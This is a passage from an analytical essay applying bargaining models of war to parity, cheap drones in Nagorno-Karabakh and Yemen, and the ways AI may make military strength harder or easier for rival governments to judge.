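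Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, argues that parity might also be dangerous because governments' information about each other is least complete when they are close to equal. He also finds more militarised conflict near parity. Some arithmetic shows why this might be so. Suppose a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength, and A, with a strength of 100, can estimate B's only to within 20 percent. If B's strength is about 100, its chance of winning could be anything from 0.44 to 0.55, a band of about 0.1. If B's strength is about 10, the band is only about 0.03 wide. With C at 0.05, the one-offer formula gives a 50 percent chance of war in the first case and none in the second.

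Parity is only a rough stand-in for this kind of uncertainty. Two equally strong states that hold open military exercises may know each other's strength better than two unequal states that keep their forces secret. Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, argues that uncertainty about the costs of a conflict determines which evenly matched pairs of states fight. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, observe that scholars blame uncertainty about military power for much conflict but have done relatively little to explain its sources.

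Uncertainty that everyone shares may even discourage war. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* summarises a second study by Bas and Schub, who measured how hard it would be to predict a war's outcome given all the other states that might join in. The outcome is hardest to predict when many states have similar strength. When this uncertainty rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent, a drop of just over a third, and the expected number of new conflicts a year fell from about 11 to less than one, a drop of more than 90 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the method, but both results suggest that shared uncertainty makes governments more cautious, as would be expected if they dislike risk. Reed's argument concerns private information rather than shared uncertainty.

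Later work casts doubt on whether parity has any effect of its own. Hegre, in *Gravitating toward War*, finds that the size of two countries and the distance between them predict conflict better than anything else in such studies. He borrows from the gravity model, in which contact between two places increases with the product of their sizes and decreases with distance. If two states have a combined size of 100, the product is 2,500 when they are equal and 900 when the split is 90 to 10. A study that ignores size could therefore attribute conflicts to parity when they arise because two large countries have more contact and more to quarrel over.

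Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, notes that new states have tended to appear in regional clusters, so neighbours often start out with similar strength and develop at a similar pace. Two new neighbours might be equally weak and also disagree about their border. Gibler measured the conditions in which states were founded in several ways, and accounting for any one of these measures removed the link between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He found no link between parity and war either.

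Gibler's explanation rests on the fact that differences in strength between countries have hardly changed over time. That weakens the old claim that parity causes conflict, but it also means the data contain few examples of a weak state catching up quickly. Most of the comparisons are between pairs of states that have long been equal and pairs that have long been unequal.

The usual index of national power would also miss much of a change in power caused by drones or AI. It averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. If a small country doubled its share of world military spending from 0.1 to 0.2 percent by buying drones, its index would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. The index also doesn't measure training or whether the equipment works. Errors like these tend to hide real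 effects, so the lack of a link between measured parity and war doesn't prove that actual parity is harmless.

*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis, tests the effect of drones directly by comparing small states with and without combat drones from 2000 to 2020. Hung expected drones to deter attacks on their owners, but allowed that they might instead encourage small states to start conflicts. The thesis found no direct relationship between owning drones and the amount of conflict. If some owners became safer and others more aggressive, as Powell's theory would predict, the two effects could cancel out in an average. Hung also found a significant link between drones and alliances, and inferred from it that drones affect conflict indirectly. But allies also supply drones, so alliances may explain which states have them.

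### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that then had a mostly Armenian population, is the usual example of drones overturning a military balance. Armenian forces had won an earlier war there in 1994 and held the mountainous region and all or part of seven surrounding districts. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. The fighting lasted 44 days and killed more than 6,000 soldiers. Russia negotiated a ceasefire that gave Azerbaijan the surrounding districts and let it keep the territory it had captured in Nagorno-Karabakh, about a third of the region.

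Before the war Azerbaijan held almost none of the disputed land. A state that holds so little is dissatisfied whenever its chance of winning is greater than its losses from fighting, measured as a share of the land's value. A 30 percent chance would be enough if those losses came to 20 percent. Azerbaijan's chances had been improving since 2006, when a new pipeline began to carry its oil to the Mediterranean. By 2020 it had more than three times Armenia's population and spent roughly three times as much on its armed forces. The gap between its power and its benefits was wide long before the Turkish drones arrived, so its delay is harder to explain than its attack.

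Drones are part of the answer. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Israeli Harops, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, but it gained only a few positions in four days of fighting. In 2020 it also had Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish drones that drop guided bombs and return to base. It sent old biplanes without pilots towards the Armenian lines as bait. Air-defence crews revealed their positions when they fired at the biplanes, and the drones could then destroy the launchers. This let Azerbaijan attack tanks, artillery and reinforcements far behind the front without risking pilots, which improved its odds and reduced its losses.

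Drones can't hold territory. In the 2020 war, Azerbaijani infantry had to fight through the mountains on foot to take Shusha, the hilltop town whose loss led Armenia to accept terms. Most of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet designs that coped poorly with small, slow aircraft such as drones. Azerbaijan also had help from Turkey, which had trained its officers for years and held joint exercises with them shortly before the war. Turkey's open support made it riskier for Russia, Armenia's ally, to step in, and Russia's treaty obligations didn't extend to Nagorno-Karabakh.

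Azerbaijan bought its drones with oil money and got the best of them from Turkey, and its army had also improved, so we can't separate these causes by looking at a single war. The 2016 fighting suggests that money and a few drones were not enough. Azerbaijan might well have regained some land in 2020 without the TB2s, but probably more slowly and with heavier losses.

The bargaining model also suggests that Armenia had reason to concede some land to a rival that was visibly outgrowing it. Azerbaijan's president had boasted that his military budget was larger than Armenia's entire state budget. Yet Armenia's position hardened. In 2019 its defence minister spoke of a "new war for new territories", and its prime minister declared that Nagorno-Karabakh was Armenia. Armenians had won the first war, held fortified positions in the mountains and lost little ground in 2016, so they had some reason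 to expect another successful defence. Azerbaijan had its own reasons for confidence in its new weapons and a committed ally. This looks like mutual optimism, although both governments were also speaking to voters and opponents.

Armenia had another reason to refuse. The surrounding districts protected Nagorno-Karabakh, so giving them up would have made that region easier for Azerbaijan to take later. Finland faced the same problem over its islands in 1939. Powell's model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a settlement doesn't change either side's odds of winning a war.

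Hung contrasts this war with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Azerbaijan's drones helped it fight more effectively for land it wanted, which suggests more conflict in future. Ukraine's drones have increased the invader's losses, which might deter another invasion. This contrast matches the table above, where the effect of improving a state's odds of winning depends on what that state already holds.

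### The Houthis against richer opponents

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, have also used cheap weapons against richer opponents. They are not a recognised state, so their campaigns are only indirect evidence about wars between states. But these campaigns help to distinguish being more likely to win from being able to do more damage.

Saudi Arabia intervened against the Houthis in 2015. By 2022 the Houthis had carried out about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks and more than 350 drone strikes, many of them on targets deep inside Saudi Arabia. Drones made up 15 percent of the strikes in 2015 and nearly 90 percent by 2022. The Houthis had no prospect of conquering Saudi Arabia, but they could keep hitting its cities and oil facilities. The two sides agreed to a truce in 2022. A year later Saudi Arabia restored relations with Iran, the Houthis' main supplier,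 reportedly in return for a promise to stop the attacks.

The Houthis had raised Saudi Arabia's cost of war, and the outcome favoured them, as the bargaining model would predict. Drones were only part of the reason. The Houthis also fired many missiles, and the Saudi-led coalition had failed to defeat them on the ground.

The same ability later contributed to new fighting in the Red Sea. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones, missiles and small boats, saying they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. They sank four ships, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. The United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets in January 2024. After a heavier American campaign in the spring of 2025, Oman brokered a deal in which the Houthis would leave American ships alone and the United States would stop its strikes.

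The Houthis survived, but the agreement gave them little they hadn't had before the campaign. They could block a trade route but couldn't defeat the navies defending it, whereas Azerbaijan used its drones to take territory. The Houthis' ability to cause damage cheaply made Saudi Arabia keener to settle, but it also made it easier for them to start a conflict with the United States, so a greater ability to cause damage keeps the peace only if its owner holds it in reserve.

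### Who can use cheap weapons

A weapon that every state can afford doesn't necessarily help weaker states catch up. Suppose two states have strengths of 40 and 60, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their total strength. The weaker state's chance is then 0.4. If both add drones worth 20, its chance rises only to 60/140, or 0.43. If each adds half of its existing strength, its chance stays at 0.4. The weaker state gets closer to parity only if it buys more drones relative to its existing strength than the stronger state does, or uses them better.

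Sceptics doubt that cheaper weapons usually let weaker states catch up. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argues that since the First World War, success on land has depended mainly on how armies use their weapons. Small units have to spread out, hide, move under cover and coordinate their movements with supporting fire. An army that does this well suffers fewer losses from any new weapon and can add that weapon to its own methods. Hung cites similar work by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, who expect combat drones to have little effect on relations between states. Hung also cites researchers who find drones most useful to a country that has integrated them into its existing forces.

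The TB2's record in Ukraine supports the sceptics. It destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russia's air defences were badly organised. Once Russia had organised its missiles and electronic jamming, large drones rarely survived, and Ukraine turned to smaller ones. The TB2 had helped to defeat Armenia, but it was much less useful against a better-defended opponent. The number of Ukrainian drone manufacturers then grew from seven before the war to more than 80, an expansion that a country with few engineers or factories could not easily copy.

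The Houthis faced a similar limit. They built airframes in Yemen but relied on Iran for the more advanced components, which were smuggled in. A weaker state without a patron would find it harder to get such components, and a patron can withdraw its help.

These limits may not last. The first drone the Houthis are known to have used, in December 2015, was a commercial quadcopter, and within four years they were hitting oil installations deep in Saudi Arabia. If software takes over more of the flying and targeting, a poorly trained army will need less skill to use drones, although it will still need soldiers who can hold the ground afterwards. For now, the sceptics' argument suggests that cheap weapons help well-organised countries with capable allies more than they help weak countries in general.

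### How smaller wars draw in great powers

If cheap weapons do lead to more wars among lesser powers, some of those wars might grow into wars between great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks this danger into four steps: a smaller war begins, great powers support opposite sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and they fail to defuse it. The expected number of great-power wars is the number of smaller wars multiplied by the probability of each later step. The paper assesses only the direction in which AI is likely to push each step, so the following figures are invented. Suppose there are 20 smaller wars in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in 30 percent of them, 10 percent of those become dangerous, and governments defuse 90 percent of the dangerous ones. The expected number of great-power wars is then 20 × 0.3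 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06. If great powers instead back opposite sides in 40 percent of the smaller wars and governments defuse only 80 percent of the dangerous ones, it rises to 0.16.

Kempkey and colleagues think that AI is somewhat likely to make both of those changes. Drones and other autonomous weapons make it cheaper to help an ally and easier to deny it. They also let a new patron replace an old one using fewer people and less equipment. Alliances can then shift quickly, leaving untested commitments. One of their examples is Azerbaijan's 2023 operation, which took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh while Russia was occupied in Ukraine. Russia didn't protect Armenia, and Armenia turned towards Western partners. Smaller wars also let great powers test weapons and learn from each other, as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have done by sharing lessons and drone parts from Ukraine.

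The main evidence against this worry is that none of the dozens of proxy wars of the Cold War led to a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management. Leaders had hours to make decisions, reliable ways to talk to each other and a shared understanding of what might start a nuclear war. AI could weaken these safeguards by speeding up combat and spreading false information, though it could also improve early warning.

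The Cold War record is less reassuring than it looks. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 5 percent chance of becoming a war between the superpowers, there would still be about a one in eight chance that none of them did. Chinese and American troops also fought each other in Korea for more than two years, which was a war between great powers if China counts as one. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. The opponent escalated anyway in 41 percent of them.

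On the other hand, governments often support proxies to avoid fighting each other. Russia worked largely through separatist forces in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, and its confrontation with NATO became far more dangerous after it openly invaded. Cheap drones would reduce the risk of direct conflict if they led great powers to send equipment instead of troops, but would increase it if they drew great powers into wars they would otherwise have stayed out of.

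## Whether AI makes military power harder or easier to judge

Analysts can count the aircraft at an airfield from satellite photographs. Military AI is harder to assess, because much of its value lies in software that outsiders can't see and its owner can change quickly. If AI increases one government's uncertainty about another's strength (w in the one-offer formula), war becomes more likely even if fighting costs as much as before. But AI can also search satellite images and forecast events, which might help governments agree on who would win.

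### Strength that nobody can count

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", and they expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images and other public sources give a fair idea of a data centre's computing capacity. The algorithms that run there are much harder to find out about, so two countries with equally large data centres may differ greatly in what they can do.

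Test scores are a poor guide too. Researchers rate AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and Rendall and colleagues consider such assessments imprecise and often wrong. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) add that results depend on computing power, because models since 2024 have been able to use more of it to reason before they answer. A model may fail a task at low effort and succeed at high effort, so an intelligence agency that tested a rival's model with little computing power could badly underestimate it. Scores in mathematics or programming are also weak evidence of how a model would perform while an enemy was jamming communications and planting false data.

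The tests may not include the strongest models, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Even a released model may not be fully available. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

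Even if a government knew exactly what a rival's software could do, it would still have to judge whether the rival's army could use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". Biddle made a similar argument about earlier weapons.

These doubts compound. Suppose A and B have forces of equal strength before they adopt AI, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total strength. If B's software could multiply its strength by anything from 0.7 (bad software can do harm) to 1.5, B's chance of winning is between 0.41 and 0.6, a range about 0.19 wide. If B's skill in using the software could multiply its strength by a further 0.7 to 1.5, the range is 0.33 to 0.69, almost twice as wide. If C is 0.3 and every value in the range is equally likely, the one-offer formula gives no risk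 of war in the first case and a risk of about 17 percent in the second.

That calculation assumes that B knows its own strength, but it may not. An army that has never used AI in combat can't be sure how well it would do. That uncertainty need not prevent a deal if both governments share it. The owner of the software usually knows more about it than its rival does, but Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already broken into its networks. The rival would then know more about that state's strength than the state did.

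Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make surprises more likely in two other ways. First, major military advances used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave rivals some warning, but an AI system might make a discovery inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. Second, some advantages may appear abruptly. In their example, a move looks good but leads into a trap that becomes clear only seven steps ahead. Software must plan at least that far to detect it, so a program that plans eight steps has an advantage over one that plans six. A government with a good estimate of a rival's software might still not know whether it can plan six steps or eight.

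Leaders who are unsure about a rival's AI don't necessarily behave more dangerously. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led a fictional nuclear power, and a nuclear-armed rival was threatening that country's ally. Researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. Only one group's briefing included an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities; the briefings were otherwise identical. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. The players without an estimate used diplomacy more, because they wanted to clear up the uncertainty.

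This result is encouraging, but the test was weak. The groups were so small that even if 4 of 15 players in one and 9 of 14 in the other had chosen a military response, a standard statistical test would not have ruled out chance. The researchers had also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the games could not show whether uncertainty led to more wars. Each country could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, which made C enormous, and when C is that large the bargaining model predicts little effect from a modest rise in w. CSIS still expects gaps in intelligence about an enemy's algorithms to make escalation more likely once two states are fighting below the nuclear level.

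### Capabilities that work only in secret

Governments could remove some of this uncertainty by showing what their AI can do. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* to introduce the problem. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it.

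Real governments have a better reason to keep a capability secret, since a rival that learns of it may find a way to counter it. Lindsay gave the same reason for hiding military AI. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe how revealing a capability can bring political gain but make it less effective in war.

Suppose A has found a flaw that would let it shut down B's air defences with a cyberattack. This raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, but if B learned of the flaw, it could repair enough of it to bring A's chance down to 0.55. Each side would lose 0.15 of the prize's value by fighting, and this time B makes the offer. If B suspects nothing, it offers 0.35, which is what war would be worth to A at even odds. With the flaw still secret, war is worth 0.55 to A, so A refuses and fights. If A reveals the flaw, B repairs what it can and offers 0.4. A therefore does better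 by keeping the secret and fighting, even though the war destroys 0.3 of the prize. A could demand 0.55 without explaining why, but a government with no secret weapon might make the same demand, so B has little reason to believe A.

Secrecy leads to war in this example only because B can repair the flaw once A reveals it. If B couldn't, A could reveal the flaw safely, B would offer 0.55, and A would have no reason to fight.

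Most scholars had concluded that states have little incentive to reveal secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that this conclusion needs qualification for long peacetime rivalries. They find that a state is more likely to disclose a capability when it could duplicate it and when the rival is unlikely to be able to counter it. By that standard, a government should hide its knowledge of a flaw in a rival's software, because the rival may be able to fix the flaw in days. It risks less by revealing large data centres, because a rival can know about them without knowing how to make them useless.

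A government can also disclose a weapon partially, showing that a stealth aircraft exists without explaining what makes it hard to detect. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its cases of the United States revealing new weapons to gain an advantage. A rival may still learn enough to start copying the aircraft. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of spreading technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long.

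AI may shorten the time that some secrets can be kept. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange coded messages, and kept it private for years before other researchers published it. Pruet and colleagues note that a good enough AI could find such secrets without help from spies. A government that expects its rivals to make the same discovery soon has less reason to save it for a future war, and may be tempted to use it early or reveal it while it can still impress others.

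### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to make a similar choice. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

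Three days earlier the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other government bodies had announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Neither the companies nor the agencies described any military use of the findings. But their announcements left other governments, like B before it makes its offer, with too little information to judge how exposed they were.

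*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outside experts tried to work out what the companies had found. Their one useful clue was that the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the companies might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption. Another expert, Bruce Schneier, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. Neither the government nor the companies had confirmed this.

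Anthropic had been much more open in the summer, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore withheld only the methods that might be harmful. This is sensible security practice, but it leaves public evidence about AI least complete for the capabilities that matter most.

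The response in December combined disclosure with secrecy. American officials called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which does not share the weaknesses, although a government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would have had good reason to say nothing. Other countries can make the same switch, but until they do, they can't be sure which of their communications are safe.

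Outsiders may learn even less in the future. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings.

### Better forecasts and closer monitoring

Technology has also made military power easier to judge. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites showed that it had very few. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in *Spying from Space* (2021) that countries with such satellites were significantly less likely to become involved in disputes that killed many people. Those countries were also unusually powerful, and several had nuclear weapons, so the satellites may explain only part of the difference.

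AI can sort through far more satellite images than human analysts can, and Pruet and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that over the previous year it had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. A shared forecast could bring two governments closer to agreement when they have read the same facts differently. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A put its own chance of winning at 0.75 and B put its own at 0.6, so no deal was possible with C at 0.3. If both trust a forecast that puts A's chance at 0.6, and each moves only a quarter of the way towards it, their estimates fall to about 0.71 and 0.55, and a deal becomes possible.

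The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel provided an unusually clean test of AI forecasting because it began after the leading models' training data ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models only the news available at each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. They asked a total of 42 questions whose answers they could later check, plus five broader ones. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. As a group, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals, unstable leadership and dealings among many parties. They tended at first to predict that the war would soon be contained, then shifted towards predicting a longer conflict as news came in.

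Li and colleagues did not intend their study as a contest between forecasters, and one war can't show how accurate the models are in general. Newer models may well do better. But the pattern matters for bargaining because a model that can analyze oil supplies and ammunition stocks can help a government estimate what a war would cost, but is less help in judging whether an opponent's threats are serious, which is one of the main things governments misjudge.

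Forecasts based on public news can also improve only so far. Gartzke argued that governments already take into account everything they can both observe, so wars result from what they can't. If one government has a hidden weapon that has left no trace in any source, the other's forecasting model will miss it too.

Closer monitoring could reveal some of what forecasts miss. Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, might help states check whether others are keeping to arms control agreements. An agreement to limit AI itself would be harder to check, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a RAND collection. Inspectors can watch the distinctive facilities of nuclear programmes,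 but civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

A state might reasonably refuse such an inspection even if it wanted peace. If A's inspectors learned enough about B's software to reduce B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4, B could expect about 0.1 less of the prize in any later settlement. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware.

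Governments could compare cruder measurements of AI capacity without seeing each other's code. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce, and how long it would take to redirect that capacity to national purposes in an emergency. But in the example above of two equal armies adopting AI, the uncertainty came from B's software and B's skill in using it, so a perfect count of B's computers would not have reduced that uncertainty.

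### Kreps's case for a fast and visible race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the long wait for it. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that AGI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They may assume the worst and build up their forces, or even attack for fear of falling behind. Kreps therefore thinks it would be safer to reach AGI quickly, as long as rivals can follow each other's progress.

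She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help keep the peace once it exists. It could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders how an opponent might interpret a move. Rivals could each build their own system and agree on how to test the systems and present the results.

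An older technology gives this argument some support. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that uncertainty about how well cannon worked at first led to more conflict. Conflict later fell because states' beliefs converged, but only after battles had demonstrated how effective cannon were.

The Cold War comparison supports Kreps less than it first appears to. The Cuban missile crisis happened in 1962, 13 years after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, when both sides already had the technology. If AGI followed that pattern, the dangerous uncertainty would continue well after AGI arrived.

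Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055 counting from 2025. That range is consistent with a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened. Rendall and colleagues reported in October 2026 that many people expected AGI within a decade and that a few thought it had already arrived. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress so far has been closer to Brundage's forecast than to Kreps's. By December 2026 the NSA and its partner agencies were saying that the latest models could solve some of the most complex open problems in mathematics.

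The case for hurrying to AGI is weaker if the wait is already short. If each year of uncertainty carries a 1 percent chance of war, the risk over 20 years is about 18 percent, and reaching AGI in half the time would reduce it to about 10 percent. If the wait is only four years, halving it reduces the risk from about 4 percent to 2 percent. Hurrying may also make each year more dangerous. Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, and that the speed of change makes international crises likely. If racing doubled the yearly risk, halving the wait would leave the total risk about the same.

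Kreps also assumes moderate transparency, in which rival governments and companies can observe test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, but not the code. Practice in 2026 only partly fits this assumption. Companies publish test results for the models they release, and large data centres are hard to hide. The December announcement even revealed that unreleased models could find flaws in important cryptography. But the companies withheld the details, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber capabilities.

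Kreps recognises that a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. The pressure to conceal progress is greatest for the capabilities that would do most to decide a war. Her conclusion depends on the race being both fast and visible, and so far it has been less visible than fast.

### When better knowledge does not bring peace

The more a government relies on its estimates of a rival's strength, the more the rival gains by distorting them. Suppose A initially thinks B's chance of winning is about 0.5. B's true chance is 0.3, but it can fake the signs of a 0.7 chance. If A ignores its sensors, faking gains B nothing. If A averages its first guess with its sensor readings, faking raises A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6. If A trusts its sensors completely, faking raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, and the share A will offer B rises with it. B would therefore be willing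 to spend twice as much on deception as when A half trusted its sensors.

Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union once made its air force look larger by flying the same aircraft over a parade several times. Image-recognition software might catch that trick, but governments would then have reason to design fakes that fool the software. Gibilisco and colleagues also cite work by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showing that states that arm in secret before bargaining will deliberately keep their strength ambiguous.

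Accurate knowledge can also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that a better understanding of a rival may encourage adventurism, because a government becomes confident that it would win. The risk is greater when only one government has this knowledge, because if both had it, the weaker could offer better terms to avoid war.

Gibilisco and colleagues analyse this in a model where B doesn't know its own strength but can pay to discover it in secret, for instance through military exercises, weapons tests or a proxy war. A then makes a single offer without knowing whether B has learned its strength.

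Suppose each side would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins, and B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If neither government knows more than that, both put B's chance at 0.5, which makes war worth 0.35 to B. Because they share this estimate, A knows B will accept 0.35 and offers it, so there is no risk of war.

But that offer gives B a reason to test its forces. Half the time, B would find that it was stronger than average, and war would then be worth an average of 0.1 more to B than A's offer. The chance to refuse in those cases is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to B, so B will run the test if it costs less than that. If A is sure that B has tested its forces, A raises its offer to 0.45 and accepts the 25 percent risk of war that the one-offer formula gives. At that offer, the test is worth only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to B.

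If testing lowers B's payoff by 0.03, neither offer is stable, because B would test if it expected an offer of 0.35 but not if it expected 0.45. In the stable outcome, B tests its forces some of the time and A offers an amount between the two. The paper's formulas give these results.

| Cost to B of testing its forces | Chance that B tests them | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.45 | 25% |
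| 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 | 34% |
| 0.045 | 82% | 0.36 | 39% |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

War is most likely when testing is fairly expensive but still worthwhile. B then tests its forces less often, which reduces the risk of war, but A also offers less, so B is more likely to refuse if it finds that its forces are strong. The lower offer has the larger effect.

AI simulations could make it cheaper for a state to learn how strong it is, though Gibilisco and colleagues don't write about AI. In the table, lowering that cost from 0.06 to 0.045 would raise the risk of war from zero to 39 percent, and lowering it further to 0.01 would reduce the risk only to 25 percent. B might reduce the risk by proving its test results to A, but B would prefer not to if they exposed a weakness.

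Cheaper war also makes it possible for A to cause a war by wrongly assuming that B has tested its forces. If each side's cost fell to 0.075, A would offer 0.375 to a B that had run the test. An untested B would refuse that offer because it would expect 0.425 from war. A could then end up at war with an opponent that it could have satisfied with a slightly better offer.

All this assumes that B learns only about its chance of winning. If B instead learns about its own costs of war, greater uncertainty can make war less likely in the model. Gibilisco and colleagues also leave out the possibility that A studies its own forces or that B's results leak.

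Better intelligence about rivals may still offset the effect of cheaper fighting. If B knows its own strength and w is 0.4, halving C from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the chance of war from 25 to 62.5 percent, as in the earlier table. If AI also halves w to 0.2, the chance returns to 25 percent because the ratio of C to w is the same as before, and each war does half as much damage. If AI halves the cost of fighting but doubles w to 0.8 by making strength harder to judge, the chance rises to 81 percent.

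The two changes may not reach the same countries. Many governments can buy cheap drones, but far fewer have their own reconnaissance satellites or early access to the best AI models. For governments that have only the drones, C could fall well before w does.

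## Overconfidence

A government is overconfident when it trusts its chances, or its own judgement, more than the available evidence warrants. The governments in the earlier examples are mostly not overconfident, because they make good use of what they know. A government with a secret ally can be optimistic without being overconfident, and an overconfident government can still win.

An overconfident government may not lower its estimate of its chances when a rival stands firm, as a rational one would. Suppose A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, so it puts its chances of winning at 0.55. A strong B always stands firm, and a weak B bluffs by standing firm half the time. If B stands firm, the probability that it is strong rises to two thirds, and a rational A lowers its estimate to 0.5. An overconfident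 A dismisses B's firmness as a bluff and keeps its estimate at 0.55. Fey and Ramsay's argument that mutual optimism can't lead rational governments to war relies on governments revising their estimates as the rational A does.

### Three forms of overconfidence

The simplest form of overconfidence is overestimating one's chances of winning. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and war would cost each of them 0.15, so C is 0.3. If each believes it would win with probability 0.7, each expects 0.55 from war. Their minimum demands then add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both, although at the true odds any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 would leave both better off than fighting. Bargaining fails because their combined overestimate, 0.4, is larger than C. Each could overestimate its chances by 0.15 and still reach a deal. If machines cut C to 0.1, bargaining would fail if each overestimated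 its chances by more than 0.05.

One overconfident government is enough to raise the risk of war. In the one-offer model with w = 0.4 and C = 0.3, if A underrates B's chances by 0.1, it offers 0.1 less than it should, and the chance of war rises from 25 to 50 percent.

Another form of overconfidence is excessive certainty, which can make war more or less likely. Suppose A is sure that B's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6. With C at 0.3, A offers 0.45 and expects no war. But B will refuse that offer if its chance is above 0.6. If the true range is 0.35 to 0.65, A runs a 17 percent risk of war that it could have avoided by offering 0.5. If the true range is 0.2 to 0.8, the same offer carries a 33 percent risk, which is less than the 50 percent that a better-informed A would knowingly accept. Excessive certainty does most harm when a government also overestimates its own chance of winning,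 because it is then sure of a wrong estimate and leaves no margin for error in its offer.

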